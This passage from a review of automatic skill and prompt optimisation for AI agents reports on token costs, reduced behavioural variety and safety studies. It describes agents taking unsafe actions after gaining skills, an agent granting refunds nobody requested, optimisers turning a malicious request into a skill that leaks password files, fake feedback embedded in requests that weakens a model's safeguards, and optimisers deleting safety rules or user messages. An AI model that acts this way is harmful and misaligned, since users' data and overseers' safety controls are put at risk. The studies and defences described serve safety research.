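Suppose the bakery's agent needs 10 turns to fill in the totals, with F = 5,000 and h = 2,000. It reads 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 tokens. The optimiser then adds a rule to reopen the saved workbook and check it, which takes two more turns. The agent now reads 60,000 + 132,000 = 192,000 tokens, so 20% more turns raise the input by 37%. The length of the rule matters much less. Adding 500 tokens to the skill without adding turns would increase the input by only 5,000 tokens.

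In the recorded attempts, when the agent took 10% more turns on the same task, it read about 14 to 16% more tokens. With the DeepSeek skills, extra turns accounted for 73% of the increase in input and the longer skill text for 21%. Across 59 edits, the change in the number of turns explained 93% of the variation in token use, while the change in the skill's length explained 10%.

The extra turns come from the rules the optimisers add. The nine DeepSeek skills gained 337 rules, and about half told the agent to re-check its work, although the seed was already a procedure for checking work. None told it to read less. Another 18 told it to act one call at a time. On AutomationBench, the share of changes made in the same turn as another change fell from 56% to at most 0.3%. On one task there, the agent passed with both the seed and SkillOpt's skill, but it read 1.42 times as many tokens with SkillOpt's.

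Some of this caution is justified, because AutomationBench saves its whole simulated world after each change, so two simultaneous changes can overwrite each other. Reading more can also be worth the money. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek read 12% fewer tokens without any skill than with the seed skill, but its success rate was 8.6 points lower.

The bill rises by less than the token count suggests, because providers charge much less for recently processed (cached) text, which made up 94 to 98% of the input. With cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price and output tokens at four times the normal price, the optimised skills cost 5 to 27% more than the seed. Some harnesses also drop or summarise old turns. When the researchers recalculated the recorded attempts as if the harness kept only the latest turn, the agent still read 5 to 36% more tokens, though a real agent with a shorter history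 might have acted differently. Loading the skill only when the agent asked for it didn't help either, because the extra turns still happened.

Optimised skills can also make a different model read more tokens. When GPT-6-Luna used the customer-service skills that the optimisers had written for DeepSeek, it read 8 to 38% more tokens than with the seed skill, and the share of tasks it solved was 3.6 to 6.2 percentage points lower.

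None of the three optimisers counted tokens when deciding which edits to keep. The edits they kept raised input tokens by about 10% on average and those they rejected by about 14%, a difference that chance could explain. Adding a token limit to the gate would not be enough, because only 5 of the 59 edits kept the validation score up without adding tokens. The researchers therefore suggest penalising each edit for the turns it adds, letting the optimiser model delete and merge rules, and showing it how much its earlier rules increased token use. They have not shown that an optimiser built this way finds skills that use fewer tokens and work as well.

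### Fewer ways of doing the task

An optimised prompt can also make a model more predictable. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, used GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B at tic-tac-toe. They counted the different sequences of moves in 200 games against an opponent that chooses at random among the squares on the most winning lines. The original prompt produced 96 and GEPA's produced 6. Against an opponent that plays perfectly, GEPA's prompt produced 2.

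The model played only modestly better with GEPA's prompt, and still much worse than a program that takes or blocks an immediate win and otherwise has no strategy. Some loss of variety is normal when play improves, because the bad moves disappear. Sha and colleagues calculated the most variety that a player of a given accuracy could have, and in their main experiments, which trained the model's weights, the trained models often fell well short of it. They did not make this comparison for GEPA's prompt, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 96 to 6 was avoidable.

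Agents with optimised skills show a milder form of the same effect. The Shanghai researchers counted a task as covered if the agent solved it in at least one of three attempts. With the hand-written seed skill, the agent covered 36 tasks that it did not cover without a skill, but no longer covered 13 that it had. With the optimised skills, it covered 57 tasks that it did not cover with the seed, but no longer covered 62 that it had. When an optimised skill raised the success rate on a task, the agent's attempts at that task usually became more alike. The optimised skills seem to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, while the range of tasks it could do stayed about the same.

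The bakery would probably welcome this, since it wants the same procedure every week. But a team that runs an agent several times and keeps the best answer would gain less from the extra runs, because similar attempts tend to fail together.

### Safety after ordinary optimisation

Benchmarks for skills consist almost entirely of legitimate tasks, so their scores can't show whether an agent has become more willing to do harm. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure this. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With these notes in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison agent had no notes, so the result does not show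 whether the strategies mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven models written records of past cases, including how well each had gone, and then a new case. One customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested, because past cases with refunds had good ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before at the expense of the user or the business. But the researchers wrote the 40 cases to test for this problem, so the figure does not estimate how often it occurs in real use.

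Zhang, Shen and colleagues (*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, 2026) tested skills directly and included the missing control. They ran GPT-5.4-nano and four open models on three benchmarks that pair harmless tasks with related harmful ones. On the harmful requests, they counted how often the agent broke the benchmark's safety rules and how often it achieved the harmful goal.

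Skills distilled from successful harmless tasks raised the completion rate on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by the same amount, from 43.1% to 53.4%. In one example, an agent without a skill refused to microwave a mobile phone because it was dangerous. With a skill that gave general guidance on household tasks, it noted the danger but still put the phone in the microwave and switched it on.

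They then optimised the skills of all five models on two of the benchmarks for 100 steps. GPT-5.4-nano wrote the edits, which were kept or rejected based on scores on harmless validation tasks. The success rate on harmless tasks rose by 9.6 points. The rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests rose by 4.9 points and the rate of completed harmful tasks by 5.4, although the optimisation used no harmful requests. The unsafe action rate rose in all ten runs. This is the most direct evidence so far of how a score-driven loop affects safety when nobody is attacking it.

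On the same two benchmarks, adding skills had already raised unsafe actions by about 11 points, a larger rise than optimisation caused. Skills written by experts had a similar effect, so automatic writing isn't the cause. The effect seems to depend on whether the skill fits the request. The agents took unsafe actions in 43.4% of cases with randomly chosen skills, almost exactly the rate with no skill, and in 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. When the researchers removed the step-by-step procedures from Qwen3-30B's skills and left the descriptions, unsafe actions fell by 8 to 19 points. Instructions that help an agent publish a web page or operate an appliance also help when the purpose is harmful.

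The models in this study had weak safeguards even without a skill, acting unsafely on 43% of harmful requests. Models with stronger safety training may be less affected. The study leaves open whether a gate could prevent the damage by rejecting edits that raise the unsafe action rate on a separate set of harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues did test a different safeguard, a checker that reviews each proposed tool call before it runs and ends the attempt if the call looks unsafe. The results for Qwen3-30B, in percent, were:

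| Benchmark | Harmless tasks done, no skill | With skill | With skill and checker | Unsafe actions, no skill | With skill | With skill and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household chores) | 62.2 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 44.0 |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 69.2 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 22.8 | 30.7 | 6.9 |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 50.8 | 60.0 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 66.2 | 20.0 |

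The agent with both skills and the checker acted unsafely less often than the agent with neither. It also kept some of its advantage on harmless tasks, but lost most of it on two of the benchmarks. The checker's false alarms are a likely reason, because a blocked call ends the attempt. On AgentHarm, the checker also lowered the score on harmless tasks for the agent without a skill, from 69.2 to 58.8.

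### When some of the tasks are malicious

An agent that learns from its users' requests will sometimes learn from bad ones. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. The optimiser turns the attempt into a skill. Later, someone else asks for the team's standard scripts, and the agent installs the one that leaks the files.

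To measure this, they ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine malicious tasks alternated with nine harmless ones in blocks of three, and the optimiser updated the skills after every block. Then they cleared everything except the skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. They tested four harnesses, all running MiniMax-M2.7, with optimisers that included SkillOpt and EvoSkill.

All 21 combinations of harness and optimiser produced unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over to the new tasks. Optimisation raised success on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and completion of malicious tasks in 17, so a team that checked only success on harmless tasks would have missed the problem. These rates are weak evidence about normal use, because half of the optimisers' training tasks were malicious and the researchers built the test around patterns that had already produced unsafe skills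 in a search for such failures.

Their defence, SafeEvolve, has one model look for unsafe passages in each new skill and another delete or narrow them, without being allowed to add text. SafeEvolve also keeps a record of harm for each skill and retires those that reach a limit. In tests on one harness, OpenClaw, it reduced harm on the new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also removed steps that the agent needed for some harmless work. A second version tries each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks before accepting it. It cut harm by 16.0 points and kept success on the new harmless tasks within 1.3 points of the result with no defence.

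### Feedback that someone has manipulated

An attacker can also target the feedback that the optimiser learns from. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* They used TextGrad to rewrite the standing instructions of GPT-4.1 over 50 steps, starting from an instruction that the model is a helpful assistant. In most runs, all the training requests were harmful. After each step, they tested the new instructions on 300 other harmful requests and recorded how often the model complied. They report the result from the worst step, because a user might stop the optimisation at any point.

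| Score given to the optimiser | Manipulation | Harmful answers at the start, % | At the worst step, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | None | 7 | 5 |
| Correctness | None | 8 | 27 |
| A second helpfulness score | None | 8 | 24 |
| Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | Attacker controls the score | 7 | 54 |
| Helpfulness | False feedback inside the requests | 7 | 30 |
| Correctness | False feedback inside the requests | 8 | 56 |
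| Helpfulness | False feedback, 10% of requests harmful | 8 | 18 |
| Helpfulness | False feedback, with a defence | 7 | 15 |

The first three rows involve no tampering with the scores, but their results differ a great deal. The helpfulness score in the first row seems to reward safe answers as well as useful ones, and after the first batch of harmful requests, the optimiser rewrote the instructions to put safety first. The other two scores separate usefulness more strictly from harmlessness, so nothing pushed the optimiser towards refusals, and the model's safeguards weakened.

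An attacker who controlled the score did the most damage for a given metric. Results were almost the same with a different optimiser, Trace, as with TextGrad. But an attacker who could only submit requests was also effective when those requests included text that imitated feedback. Combined with the correctness score, this worked as well as controlling the score. The true helpfulness score averaged 0.57 during the attack, slightly below the 0.61 in the honest run, which might warn a team that watches for it.

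The defence was to mark where each user's request begins and ends, so that the optimiser model can distinguish it from real feedback. This cut the rise in harmful answers from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness score. The defence does not remove the problem, but it adds so little overhead that any optimiser that learns from outside users' requests should probably include it. Zhao and colleagues also suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating large disagreements, but they have not tested this.

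Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, found that people can also turn ordinary prompt optimisers against a model's safeguards.

### Restrictions that the optimiser can edit

A skill may contain safety rules, and an optimiser that can delete text can delete them. Suppose the bakery's skill includes a rule never to email an order file to anyone outside the company. No workbook task tests this rule, so removing it does not lower the score. SkillOpt rejects a new version that only ties the old score, but it would still accept the deletion if another edit in the same step raised the score.

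An optimiser can easily break something that its tasks leave out. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let models rewrite the harness they ran in and accepted any version that passed a few basic checks, without comparing scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's last edit added a rule that made one category of tasks in the agent benchmark GAIA2 impossible to complete, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. Xu had mixed some previously solved tasks into the batch to guard against this, but none came from that category.

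The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did more damage. It made its harness delete old messages to save space, then cut the history the harness kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. In tasks that involved talking to a user, the harness deleted the user's requests, and the agent inspected its surroundings until time ran out. Luna mistook the longer attempts for useless repetition and made the harness delete even more. Luna's average score ended 9.2 points below that of the 49-line harness it started from.

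Xu warns that an agent with this much freedom may also remove safety restrictions written into the harness, but does not report a model doing so. Xu advises developers to keep safeguards outside the part that the agent can edit and to review the new code before using it. In Xu's experiments, the agent could not change the program that calls the model and runs its commands, and it worked in an isolated environment with limited internet access.

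The same advice applies to skills. A sentence in a skill file only influences what the model decides to do, even if no optimiser ever edits it. If the bakery wants to be sure that order files stay inside the company, it should block outgoing email in the harness's permission settings, which no edit to the skill can change.
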